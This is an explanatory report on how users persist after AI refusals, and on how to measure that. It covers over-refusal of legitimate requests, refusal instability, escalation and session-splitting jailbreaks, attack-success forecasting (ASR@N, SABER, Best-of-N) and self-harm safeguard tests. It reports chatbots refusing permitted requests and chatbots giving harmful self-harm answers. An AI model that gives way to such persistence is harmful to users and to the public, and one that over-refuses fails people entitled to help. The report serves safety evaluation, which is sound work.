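# Repeated rephrasing after refusal: measuring and countering persistent attempts to get harmful information from AI models

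## Repeated rephrasing, refusal and the kinds of persistence

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that write text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with weapons or for methods of self-harm. A refusal is a response that withholds some or all of what a user asked for. The user can then reword the request, open a new chat, or come back under another account. Each try at getting a given answer is an attempt, even if the wording stays the same. A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give what its developers trained it to refuse.

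Users who stay after a refusal mostly try again. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, examined two large public collections of chatbot conversations, with models dating from 2023 to 2025, and had a language model sort 3,046 messages that users sent straight after a refusal. Of the messages containing text, 58% repeated or rephrased the refused request and another 20% turned to jailbreak-style tactics such as role-play or threats. When the model had answered the previous request, the share using such tactics was 6.5%. These figures leave out the people who gave up. For about half the models that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal cut the chance of any further message by 3 to 17 percentage points. Both collections also come from free research sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, so the mix of replies on a consumer product may well differ.

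### Why one refusal does not settle a request

A language model can give different replies to the same question. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely piece. If "I can't" and "Sure" both have some chance of opening the reply, the model can refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. Kireyev found the same request for a fan-fiction episode based on the Disney film *Encanto*, word for word, in ten conversations with a version of GPT-4. The model refused nine times and wrote the episode once.

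*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this variation by putting 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, with five random seeds (the numbers that fix the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts drew more than one label. A user of one chatbot would usually see less variation, because this range pools all four temperatures. At a temperature of 1.0 alone, 13% to 24% of prompts changed label over the five runs. At zero, where the software always takes the most likely next piece of text, 5% to 12% still did, which Larsen attributes to small arithmetic differences in the graphics processors and to mistakes by the labelling model.

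The consistency of replies varied widely with the subject of the request. Of 112 prompts about copyrighted text, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of a prompt's 20 replies carried the same label. No self-harm prompts were unstable, which is encouraging for crisis safeguards, but this result rests on only 15 prompts, which Larsen selected by keyword, and on models far smaller than the ones most people use.

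Rewording a prompt can also change whether a model refuses it, even with the randomness turned down. In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) ran about 10,000 harmless prompts, in clusters of paraphrases, at temperature zero. They compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, two small open models, each refused just under 5% of the prompts, so they would look equal on an ordinary refusal count. Yet 41% of Mistral's refusals counted as severe contradictions of nearby acceptances, against 0.4% of Qwen's. The test for a valid paraphrase was fairly loose, and some pairs probably differ in meaning as well as wording. But both models faced the same prompts, and the gap is too wide for loose pairing alone to explain.

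Many services add a separate safety classifier to check incoming messages or outgoing replies, and these classifiers have the same weakness. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports the safety scores that Llama Guard 3, a widely used classifier from Meta, assigned to one polite refusal and a series of rewordings of it. The average score stayed between 0.96 and 1.00. But for every rewording, the score shifted by more than 0.94, nearly the full width of the scale, on at least one prompt, and a persistent user needs only one such exception.

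A user can also persist by starting a new chat. A session is one chat with its own message history, and the model works from that history plus whatever else the service supplies. By default, a new chat contains no record of an earlier refusal. Memory features have begun to change this. OpenAI offers a setting that lets ChatGPT use relevant information from past conversations to personalize its replies, although OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that users can also start a chat with personalization off. Notebookcheck (2026) reports, from OpenAI's help pages, that separate safety features can take limited account of earlier chats, but only in rare cases where the risk is high.

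### Four patterns of persistence

Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot for a reading group and tells it never to reveal the murderer in this month's novel. An impatient reader could try to find out in several ways.

The reader could ask "Who did it?" in one new chat after another, hoping to get an answer by chance. Or the reader could stay in one chat and reword the question, from "Who did it?" to "Whom do the police arrest in the last chapter?" The reader could also escalate gradually, asking first about the setting, then about the suspects and their motives, and only then which motive fits the evidence. Or the reader could split the question up, asking in one chat where the butler was at midnight and in another, perhaps from a second account, who owned the knife, and then combine the answers. Splitting a forbidden task into questions that each look harmless is called decomposition. BISI's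 *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the international expert report of that name, lists both rephrasing and decomposition among the ways users still obtain harmful outputs.

The patterns differ in where a defender can find evidence of them. *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), sorts 45 published attack methods by how the attacker arranges the harmful intent. In *dialogue escalation*, the intent builds up through the content of the conversation. In *strategy refinement*, the attacker keeps the same goal but revises the approach. In *trajectory branching*, the attacker explores several related conversations at once and uses what happens in one to steer the others. In *session splitting*, the attacker divides the goal among isolated chats. One method can combine several of these. For each, Li and colleagues ask whether a monitor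 must see a single turn, a whole session or several linked sessions to detect the intent.

Their widest view, "cross-session", covers two different tasks, which the table separates. Linking chats from one account takes only that account's history, while linking chats from several accounts means searching the traffic of many unrelated people for the few chats that belong together.

| Pattern | What a single message contains | What a defender must see to notice the pattern | Category in Li and colleagues |
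|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating in fresh chats | The whole request | One user's history, or traffic from many accounts if the user switches | None, unless results from one chat steer the next (trajectory branching) |
| Rewording within one chat | Usually the whole request, in new words | The conversation | None for bare rephrasing; strategy refinement if the approach changes |
| Escalating gradually | A step that looks innocent | The conversation | Dialogue escalation |
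| Splitting across chats or accounts | A fragment that looks innocent | One user's history, or traffic from many accounts | Session splitting |

The second column matters most for the choice of safeguard. When a user repeats or rewords a request, every message still contains the forbidden request, so a filter that reads messages one at a time can catch it on any attempt. But the filter is unreliable, so the user's chance of getting through grows with the number of attempts. A record of past attempts would help here mainly by showing how many there have been. With gradual escalation and splitting, a single message may contain nothing to catch, so even an accurate filter lacks the information it needs. Here a record helps by allowing the messages to be judged together. A stateful monitor, a detector that keeps past queries and uses them to judge new ones, can in principle either count attempts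 or combine messages.

Li and colleagues distinguish plain repetition from multi-turn jailbreaks, and one of their experiments supports the distinction. They put the same harmful requests to four models directly, with minor rewording after each refusal, and by gradual escalation from safe topics. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model ends up answering. For GPT-4o, it was 12% for the direct request, 18% with rewording and 71% with escalation. The order was the same for the other three models. Rewording added between 2 and 6 percentage points to the direct request, and escalation added a further 35 to 59.

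Rewording may still be a serious problem, because the test covered only a fixed number of rewordings, not the attempts of someone who comes back in fresh chats for weeks. Such comparisons are also easy to get wrong because, as *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out, a higher success rate may simply reflect a larger search budget. Li and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the conversations about equally long. In a second experiment, they held the number of turns fixed and changed only the order in which the lead-up questions grew more sensitive. On Llama-3, a steadily rising order succeeded 82% of the time, against 46% when the lead-up stayed mild throughout. On Vicuna-7b, an older and weakly defended model, both reached 96%. Careful escalation seems to help mainly against models that resist cruder methods.

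### Who persists, and why the reply should differ

At least three kinds of people keep asking after a refusal, and a second or third attempt does not show which kind is asking. A reply that suits one kind of person can harm another.

An attacker seeking a dangerous capability, such as a working cyberattack, needs to succeed only once and loses little from each refusal. The right response is to keep refusing and to keep track of earlier attempts, since a provider can learn something from the tenth attempt that it couldn't from the first. Explaining in detail why a request failed can help the attacker by showing what to change.

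A model should not give a person in crisis a means of self-harm, even on the tenth request, but refusal is only part of the reply because the person asking is also the one at risk. Persistence may not look like an attack, either. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) describes a test in which a scripted user with suicidal thoughts turns down the chatbot's suggestions to seek help elsewhere, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The scripted user then changes the subject to medieval history. A system built to spot attackers would detect nothing hostile in these messages and might treat the change of subject as a sign that the danger had passed.

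Repeating the same refusal serves someone in crisis badly. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of emotionally and ethically sensitive chats, reports that word-for-word refusals lead to an "interactional dead end", in which the user escalates or leaves. It recommends pairing the safety message with an acknowledgement of the user's position and a constructive next step. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates for recognizing risk that emerges over time. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) introduced an optional feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative whom the company may notify if the user seems to be at risk. A record of earlier messages is a reason to restrict responses to an attacker, and when the user is in crisis it is also a reason to involve another person.

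The last of the three has a legitimate purpose and was refused by mistake. Refusing a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal, and rewording is the natural remedy. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes a student who, after a refusal, recast a question as a request for advice on how to answer it. ChatGPT gave a usable outline and then a sample answer, and the detour took two turns. Another student replied to a refusal with an insult and left. Refusals in that study stemmed from stated limits on what the system could do, not from safety rules.

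In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) measured how well models recover from such mistakes. They took 398 requests that sound harmful but have a harmless purpose. For each request, they drew up a checklist of the information the user could properly receive. The first replies of 14 models covered only 10.5% to 37.6% of the checklist. A language model then played the user and followed up. Explaining the harmless purpose was the most effective single type of follow-up. Coverage over the whole conversation reached 37% to 75% when at least one follow-up did this, and 15% to 50% when the user only pushed back, rephrased or made small talk.

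The share of conversations with at least one harmful reply also rose, from 8% to 12% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 9% to 65% for Qwen3-Next-80B. Part of the rise comes from longer conversations, which give a model more chances to produce a harmful reply, but the gap between the two models shows that some models are far more cautious than others about giving way to an explanation. The benchmark doesn't test dishonest users. Zheng and colleagues fixed every user's purpose as harmless in advance, but an attacker can type the same explanation.

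### Judging messages and tracking intent

Most disagreement over safeguards against persistence is about how much of a user's past activity should count. *Per-message refusal* means judging each message on its own. *Intent tracking* means using earlier messages, chats or accounts to infer what a user is trying to obtain. *Cumulative refusal*, a descriptive label rather than an established term, means considering earlier refusals and stated intentions when judging a later, reworded request.

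The bookshop's chatbot shows how these differ. Under per-message refusal, it will say where the butler was at midnight, even if it refused to answer "Who did it?" ten minutes earlier. With intent tracking, it can connect the two questions. Its policy then determines how it responds, and under cumulative refusal the earlier refusal counts against answering. Tracking can also help the user. If a reader has mentioned finishing the book and preparing to lead the discussion, the chatbot has a reason to talk about the ending.

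Cumulative refusal is weak because refusals are unstable. If the first refusal was a mistake or happened by chance, a policy that counts it carries the error into everything the user asks afterwards. The *Encanto* fan, for example, would have had nine mistaken refusals on record.

Giving a detector more of the conversation does not always improve detection. Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, tested a jailbreak detector that reads a model's internal signals, using human-written multi-turn attacks and real, harmless conversations. The detector separated the two best when it scored one user message at a time, and got worse as they fed it more of the conversation, apparently because the harmless turns diluted the signal. An alarm threshold they had set on artificial chats flagged more than 90% of the real harmless conversations. The study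 covers one type of detector, and the advantage of shorter stretches of text reversed on a second model.

Studies therefore need to test whether a system that tracks intent gives out fewer harmful answers than one that judges each message alone, when both wrongly refuse users at the same rate. If it does, they also need to test whether tracking one conversation is enough to get that benefit, or whether the system must look at one person's history or the traffic of many accounts.

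## Measuring how success grows with the number of attempts

A model that gives a harmful answer on 1% of attempts will almost always pass a test that sends the request once. But *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a user who sends the same request 90 times has about a 60% chance of getting the answer. Any comparison of safeguards, such as intent tracking and per-message refusal, therefore depends on how many attempts the user gets. ASR@N, the attack success rate at N attempts, makes that number explicit. It is the share of requests in a test set that get a harmful answer within N attempts.

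### Equal and independent attempts

Assume that every attempt at a request has the same chance p of success, and that no attempt affects any other. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

P(success within N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 1%, the chance of at least one success is just under 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and over 99% after 500. If better training halves p, a user needs only about twice as many attempts to reach the same chance of success, and a script can send the extra messages with little effort.

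Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. They repeated each request 100 times in its original wording, at the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running open models. On a single attempt, the model had answered none of the 50. After 100 attempts, a language model acting as judge counted at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the share at about 42%. Since the wording never changed, random variation in the replies was enough to get past the refusals.

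### Requests that differ in vulnerability

The formula describes one request, but a test set contains many, and some are much easier to get answered than others. Write θ (theta) for the chance of success per attempt on a particular request. Then

ASR@N = 1 − E[(1 − θ)^N]

where E stands for the average over all the requests in the set.

Two test sets can have the same success rate on one attempt but very different rates after many. Suppose a set contains two requests, each with a 10% chance of success per attempt. Within 100 attempts, both will almost certainly succeed. If one request instead has a 20% chance and the other has none, the average is still 10%, but ASR@N can never rise above 50%. Differences between requests always lower ASR@N over repeated attempts, because the easy requests succeed early and the harder ones remain. Putting a test set's average rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N therefore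 overstates the risk from repeated attempts, sometimes by a lot.

### The SABER formula

To forecast the curve, an evaluator needs to know how θ varies across requests. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that θ follows a Beta distribution. They call their method SABER. "Best-of-N" means making N attempts and keeping the most successful one.

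The Beta distribution is a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β. A small α means that many requests have a θ close to zero and very rarely succeed, while a large β means that few succeed nearly every time. The average of θ is α/(α + β), which is also the success rate on a single attempt.

The derivation is short. The density of the distribution, meaning the relative frequency of each value of θ, is

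θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β), the beta function, is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. To average (1 − θ)^N over the requests, multiply it by this density and integrate from 0 to 1. The multiplication only raises the exponent of (1 − θ) from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the integral is another beta function, B(α, β + N). The exact result is

ASR@N = 1 − B(α, β + N) / B(α, β) = 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

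Here Γ, the gamma function, extends factorials to numbers that are not whole: Γ(5) is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, and Γ(4.4) lies between Γ(4) = 6 and Γ(5). When N is large, the last fraction is close to N^(−α), which gives the SABER formula:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) · N^(−α)

The term Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) is a constant that sets the height of the curve, and α sets how fast the curve changes. Every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the share of requests still unanswered by 10^(−α). That share falls by 60% each time if α is 0.4, and by 37% if α is 0.2. A larger α means success climbs faster towards 100%. One passage of the paper reverses this relationship, but the paper's formulas are clear.

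Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values, the average chance of success per attempt is 0.4/4.4, or 9.1%, and the constant is about 1.69. For one attempt, the approximate formula gives 1 − 1.69, an impossible success rate of −69%, so it needs a correction when N is small. The paper replaces N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which is N + 3.7 here. For ten attempts, the corrected formula gives 1 − 1.69 × 13.7^(−0.4), or about 41%.

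| Attempts per request | Requests differ (α = 0.4, β = 4) | Every request has a 9.1% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | over 99.9% |

Because requests differ in this way, getting 95% of them answered takes about 6,600 attempts at each, compared with 32 if they were all alike.

Under the model, the expected chance that the next attempt succeeds after n failed attempts at a request is α/(α + β + n). In the example, this chance drops from 9.1% at the start to 2.8% after ten failures and 0.4% after 100. It drops because a request that has failed 100 times is more likely to be one with a low chance of success on every attempt, not because the safeguard has become stronger.

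### From Best-of-N to forecasts

Large experiments on repeated attempts came before the theory. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes and colleagues (2024) sent models many randomly altered copies of each harmful request, with changes as crude as scrambled letters and odd capitals. With 10,000 samples per request, they reached success rates of 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models are long out of date, so we can infer little about current ones from these figures. The more lasting finding was that success rose smoothly enough with the number of samples to extrapolate, following a nearly straight line on suitable logarithmic scales. The SABER formula predicts much the same line once success is close to 100%, with α as its slope.

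Feng and colleagues then tested how well a small experiment could predict a large one. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, in 12 combinations of three automated attacks, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. For each request in each combination, they collected 10,000 attempts, enough to establish the true success rate at 1,000 attempts. They then forecast that rate from random samples of 100 attempts per request.

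Their preferred forecast starts from the success rate measured at n attempts and uses the formula only for the remaining stretch:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

In the worked example, 26% of requests are still unanswered after 100 attempts. Multiplying by 10^(−0.4) leaves about 11% unanswered after 1,000.

Across the 12 combinations, the forecasts missed by an average of 1.66 percentage points. This figure appears in the paper's abstract and matches the average of the 12 errors it lists, although its introduction says 1.25. A simpler method, which took each request's observed success rate as its true one, missed by 12.04 points. It assumed that a request with no successes in 100 attempts would never succeed. Yet a request with a true success rate of 1% per attempt has a 37% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, and almost no chance of none in 1,000.

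The most successful attack also depended on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a model trained to write attack text did better on a single attempt than random changes to letters and capitals, with success rates of about 27% and 15% according to the fitted distributions. The random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts, and by 1,000 they had a success rate of 93%, compared with 75% for the trained attack. The trained attack had an α of only 0.16, against 0.37 for the random changes, so it tended to work quickly or hardly at all. A safety team that tested each attack only once would have misjudged which was the greater risk from persistent users.

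Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, which matters for safety because they understated the risk. The worst predicted 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. The Beta distribution passed a statistical check in nine combinations and failed it in three, and it may fit worse elsewhere. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports data that no single Beta distribution could represent, because some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt while many never succeeded in 100 attempts.

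If the requests' chances of success per attempt follow a Beta distribution, every request succeeds eventually, so the forecast always heads towards 100%. Feng and colleagues describe an alternative where a fraction π of requests can never succeed and the curve levels off at 1 − π. But a request with a true chance of 0.1% will fail 100 times in a row about nine times in ten, and will then look exactly like one with no chance at all. More careful fitting can't separate the two, so whether the curve has a ceiling is largely an assumption until someone runs a longer test.

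Researchers also disagree about the shape of the curve. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) argues that success doesn't follow a clean power law (a relationship like N^(−α)). Other work had found that the share of unanswered requests eventually starts to shrink exponentially, which *Escaping Alignment* attributes to the limited size of test sets. In any finite set, the hardest request that can still succeed is eventually the only one left, and the share then shrinks in proportion to (1 − θ)^N. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, makes the related point that success at large numbers of samples depends on the prompts for which the model is safest, and that adding an attack string to the prompts changes that end of the distribution.

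A fitted α therefore applies only to the combination of requests, attack, model and judge it was measured on. Feng and colleagues tested only fairly small models and left out the costly frontier ones. Their results support forecasting up to about ten times the measured number of attempts, with some allowance for underestimation, but I would not trust a forecast for a million attempts based on a hundred.

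### Whether conversation adds anything beyond extra tries

Reports on multi-turn attacks often compare a single message with a conversation of several, which gives the conversation more chances to succeed. In *AutoAdv*, an automated attack by Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025), one language model rewrites a request each time another refuses it. They report a success rate of 35% on Llama-3.1-8B with one turn and 86% with up to five, and credit the rise to how the attacker adapts during the conversation. But at least one of five independent tries at 35% each would succeed 1 − 0.65^5 of the time, or 88%, so by this estimate the conversation added nothing beyond the extra tries.

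This calculation assumes that all requests are equally vulnerable. If their success rates instead vary widely, following a Beta distribution with α = 0.35 and β = 0.65, the average is still 35%, but five independent tries would succeed on only about 60% of requests. The conversation would then account for the other 26 percentage points. The two published rates aren't enough to determine which assumption is right. Repeating the single-turn attack five times on each request would have settled the question.

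The revised *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Saban and Zagula, 2025) reports 95% success on the same model within six turns, a "24% improvement" over a single turn. If that means percentage points, a single turn now succeeded about 71% of the time, and the apparent benefit of conversation fell from 51 points in the earlier version to 24. Both the test requests and the scoring changed between versions. Under the revised scoring rule, any reply that doesn't refuse counts as a success unless it gets the lowest possible mark for both convincingness and specificity, so a vague and useless reply can pass.

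A fair comparison would give every condition the same number of messages to the target model, the same attacker and the same judge. With a budget of five messages, an evaluator could run four versions:

- the original request, sent in five fresh chats;
- five rewordings in fresh chats, written without seeing any replies;
- five rewordings in fresh chats, each written after the attacker has seen the previous refusal;
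- five messages in one chat, again with the attacker responding to each refusal.

Each item on the list after the first adds one feature to the item before it: new wording, then learning from refusals, then a history that the target model can see. Only the difference between the last two items measures the effect of the conversation itself.

Some published comparisons come close to this. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) adjusts the settings of its single-turn baselines so that all methods send the target a similar number of messages. One baseline gets five tries and learns from each, although the target never sees the earlier ones. The multi-turn attacks get up to five turns. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that conversations exposed more weaknesses than single adversarial prompts with the same harmful aims. However, it counted a whole conversation of up to six turns as one attempt, so its result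 mixes the effect of dialogue with the effect of sending more messages.

The size of the budget can change which attack looks strongest. *MT-JailBench* ran five published multi-turn attacks with their original settings, allowing up to 50 interactions with the target, and again with a limit of 10 and no restarts. It also compared each attack's own judge with a stricter rule, under which three judges had to agree on a success. These are the results for GPT-5:

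| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Limited budget, own judge | Limited budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| FITD | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| XTeaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Crescendo moved from last place to second, though its success rate changed little. CoA's success rate fell 35 points with the smaller budget and another 35 with the stricter judging. FITD's success rate hardly depended on the budget, but nearly all of its apparent success disappeared when other judges had to confirm it.

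Chance variation can also account for some of the success that researchers attribute to planning. *MT-JailBench* compared an attack that repeated one fixed strategy with random changes in wording to an attack that planned a different strategy for each run. The fixed strategy reached a high success rate sooner, and both attacks ended with about the same rate.

Dialogue does seem to have an effect of its own. The strongest evidence comes from the experiment by Li and colleagues described earlier, in which gradual escalation beat rewording by a wide margin in conversations of about equal length. An attacker may not need the whole conversation, though. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) replayed successful attacks in new chats after removing the earliest messages. On average, about half of the messages were enough to recover the same progress. The removed messages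 may still have helped the attacker work out what to ask later.

### How to measure the curve

An evaluator should first define an attempt and fix the budget. "Ten attempts" could mean ten messages, ten fresh chats or ten conversations of six turns each, and these give the attacker very different opportunities. The way attempts are arranged matters as well as their total number. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B, an older open model. The first repeatedly rewrites the request, and it succeeded 64% of the time with five separate searches of up to five rounds each. The second uses a fictional scenario, and it succeeded 32% of the time with a single reply. They then allowed each attack at most five replies, which left the rewriting attack with one search. Its success rate fell to 16%, while the fictional-scenario attack's rose to 66%. Because the change gave the rewriting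 attack both fewer replies and fewer starting points, the experiment can't separate their effects.

An evaluator must also decide how many requests to test and how many times to try each one. With about 800 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues got a smaller forecasting error from 80 requests tried 10 times each (2.98 points) than from 40 requests tried 20 times (3.46) or 159 tried 5 times (3.42). With ten times as many attempts, the choice made almost no difference. An evaluator with only a small set of requests should use all of them and repeat each as many times as the total number of attempts allows.

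During the test, the evaluator should save every reply and record the number of successes for each request. Stopping at the first success saves money but throws away information about θ. With a full record, one set of attempts yields the whole curve up to the number made. If a request succeeded c times in n attempts, the chance that a random selection of N of those attempts contains at least one success is

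1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from n. For a request with 3 successes in 100 attempts, the chance within 10 attempts is about 27%. Averaging this figure over all requests gives ASR@10, with no assumption about how θ varies. The method, which comes from tests of code-writing models, can't go beyond n, so larger numbers of attempts still need a forecast.

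The more attempts a judge scores, the more likely it is to mislabel at least one. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless replies as successes, and its errors are independent. A model that never gives a harmful answer would then have a measured ASR@N of 1 − 0.99^N, which is 63% at 100 attempts, and its curve would look like a real safety failure. Even an error rate of 0.1% would produce a false ASR@100 of almost 10%.

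The measured success rate of repeated requests to Llama 2 depended heavily on how success was judged. When Nguyen and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, ASR@100 was 100%. It was 80% with a trained classifier and 50% with the judge that also scored how specific and convincing the reply was. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. In another test, which translated requests into less widely spoken languages, the rate was 96.0% by refusal phrases and 2.7% by the stricter judge. Of 50 final replies from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English.

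People auditing a judge should therefore check the replies that decided the result, especially those for requests with only one or two successes in the whole run. A random sample of all replies would consist mostly of refusals and could make the judge look more accurate than it is. The evaluator should also run the judge on replies known to be harmless and estimate how many false successes to expect at the full budget. SABER doesn't remove these errors, because it forecasts how often the judge will report a success. In the SABER experiments, the two judges differed by almost 10 points on the same attack against Llama-3.1-8B after 1,000 attempts.

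The report should show the success rate at several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and mark which results are measured and which are forecast. It should also include results for the unmodified request, repeated as many times as the attack, to show what the attack adds to plain repetition. Microsoft's *SABER*, a free software package, takes the number of successes and attempts for each request and returns a forecast with a confidence interval. It can also estimate how many attempts it would take to reach a chosen success rate, but these estimates are rougher. From 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that 95% success would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

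Their interval for the preferred forecast also leaves out some uncertainty. They allow for error in α but treat the measured starting point, ASR@n, as exact and assume the Beta distribution is correct. Repeating the whole calculation on random resamples of the requests would account for error in the starting point. Comparing forecasts with and without a group of requests that never succeed would show how much the forecast depends on the choice of distribution.

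### When attempts affect one another

It is reasonable to assume that attempts are independent when a script sends the same request to an unchanged model in fresh chats, but not when the attacker learns from earlier attempts. *AutoAdv* stores the approaches that worked and reuses them on later requests, so the attacker is better informed near the end of a test than at the start. A forecast of success based on early attempts would then be too low. Within one chat, earlier refusals are also part of the model's input, which can change how it responds to the next message. People in distress don't search for a weakness as a script does, so self-harm safeguards need tests built around realistic conversations.

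A provider can also break the independence between attempts by updating the model or blocking the account. If a monitor cut off each account after ten attempts, success in the worked example would stop at 41% instead of climbing to 89%. But a user with ten accounts could make 100 attempts and reach 74%, so the benefit of a limit depends on whether the provider can tell that the accounts belong to the same user.

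An evaluator can check whether the attacker is learning from earlier attempts by comparing the success rate on the first ten attempts at each request with the rate on the last ten. If attempts are independent, the two rates should be about equal. This check works only if the test continued after each success. If testing stopped at the first success, the later attempts would include only the harder requests, so the rate would fall even if no attempt had affected another. If the rates differ in a test that did continue, the measured curve still describes that attacker on that system, but the SABER formula can't be relied on to extend the curve to more attempts.

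## Testing self-harm safeguards over repeated attempts and long conversations

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, advised him on methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. OpenAI called the death "tragic" in its court filing but denied responsibility, according to Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*. At the end of December 2025, none of the wrongful-death suits against the company had reached trial. The litigation has since grown, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs, alleging a wide range of wrongs.

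Adam Raine talked with ChatGPT for months. The conversations included over 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts, according to Morrin (2026) in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*. ChatGPT sometimes responded to the danger, issuing 74 warnings according to the headline of a Washington Post analysis, *74 suicide warnings* (2025). A test that checked only whether ChatGPT ever warned the user would have counted these conversations as a success.

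OpenAI discussed the limits of its systems with distressed users in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the same month as the lawsuit. It has also acknowledged, as Morrin notes, that its safeguards are less reliable in longer conversations. In October 2025 the company released results from a 40-turn test of suicide and self-harm risk (a turn is one user message and the reply to it). The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the number of earlier messages grew, while the October version was more stable. Anthropic published results from a multi-turn test that December, apparently of 15 turns, but gave only overall rates, which don't show whether a model fails early or late in a conversation.

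Many multi-turn tests stop after about five turns because short conversations are cheaper to run and easier to label. But harmful exchanges can last for hundreds of turns over days or weeks. Morrin recommends checking short tests against occasional long ones and reporting how replies change from turn to turn.

Long conversations don't weaken every model's safeguards. In a preprint that IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* dates to April 2026, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested five models with a simulated patient who had delusions. The models that scored higher on safety became more cautious as the chats went on, according to 404 Media. A long history contains both more evidence of danger and more pressure to agree, and models evidently differ in which affects them more.

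### Asking the same question 100 times

The simplest test of persistence is to ask the same question repeatedly in the same wording. A team led by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, wrote 30 questions about suicide. Thirteen mental health clinicians rated each question by how likely it was that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves. The team then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times and recorded whether each of the 9,000 replies was a direct answer.

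*AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never directly answered a question in the highest risk category. In the next-highest category, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. The chatbots also withheld useful answers. ChatGPT often declined low-risk requests for support, such as where to find help online, and consistently gave an outdated hotline number.

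Even 100 refusals in a row can't prove that a question will never get a direct answer. The perfect result on the most dangerous questions is fairly strong evidence because it covers several questions. However, it applies only to single messages sent to models from late 2024.

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, repeated the test on three newer OpenAI models and on Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. They used the same 30 questions, again 100 times each, with a language model as judge. These are the shares of replies that answered directly:

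| Clinicians' risk rating | Questions | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 6 | 0% | 13.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| High | 5 | 33.6% | 78.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| Medium | 10 | 61.9% | 68.7% | 66.1% | 18.3% |
| Low | 5 | 89.0% | 93.0% | 92.4% | 26.6% |
| Very low | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5.3% |

GPT-5.1's 13.7% average comes almost entirely from one question, which it answered directly 81% of the time, so a user asking that question would hardly need to persist. Because the model nearly always refused the other five, the average doesn't describe how it responded to any single question.

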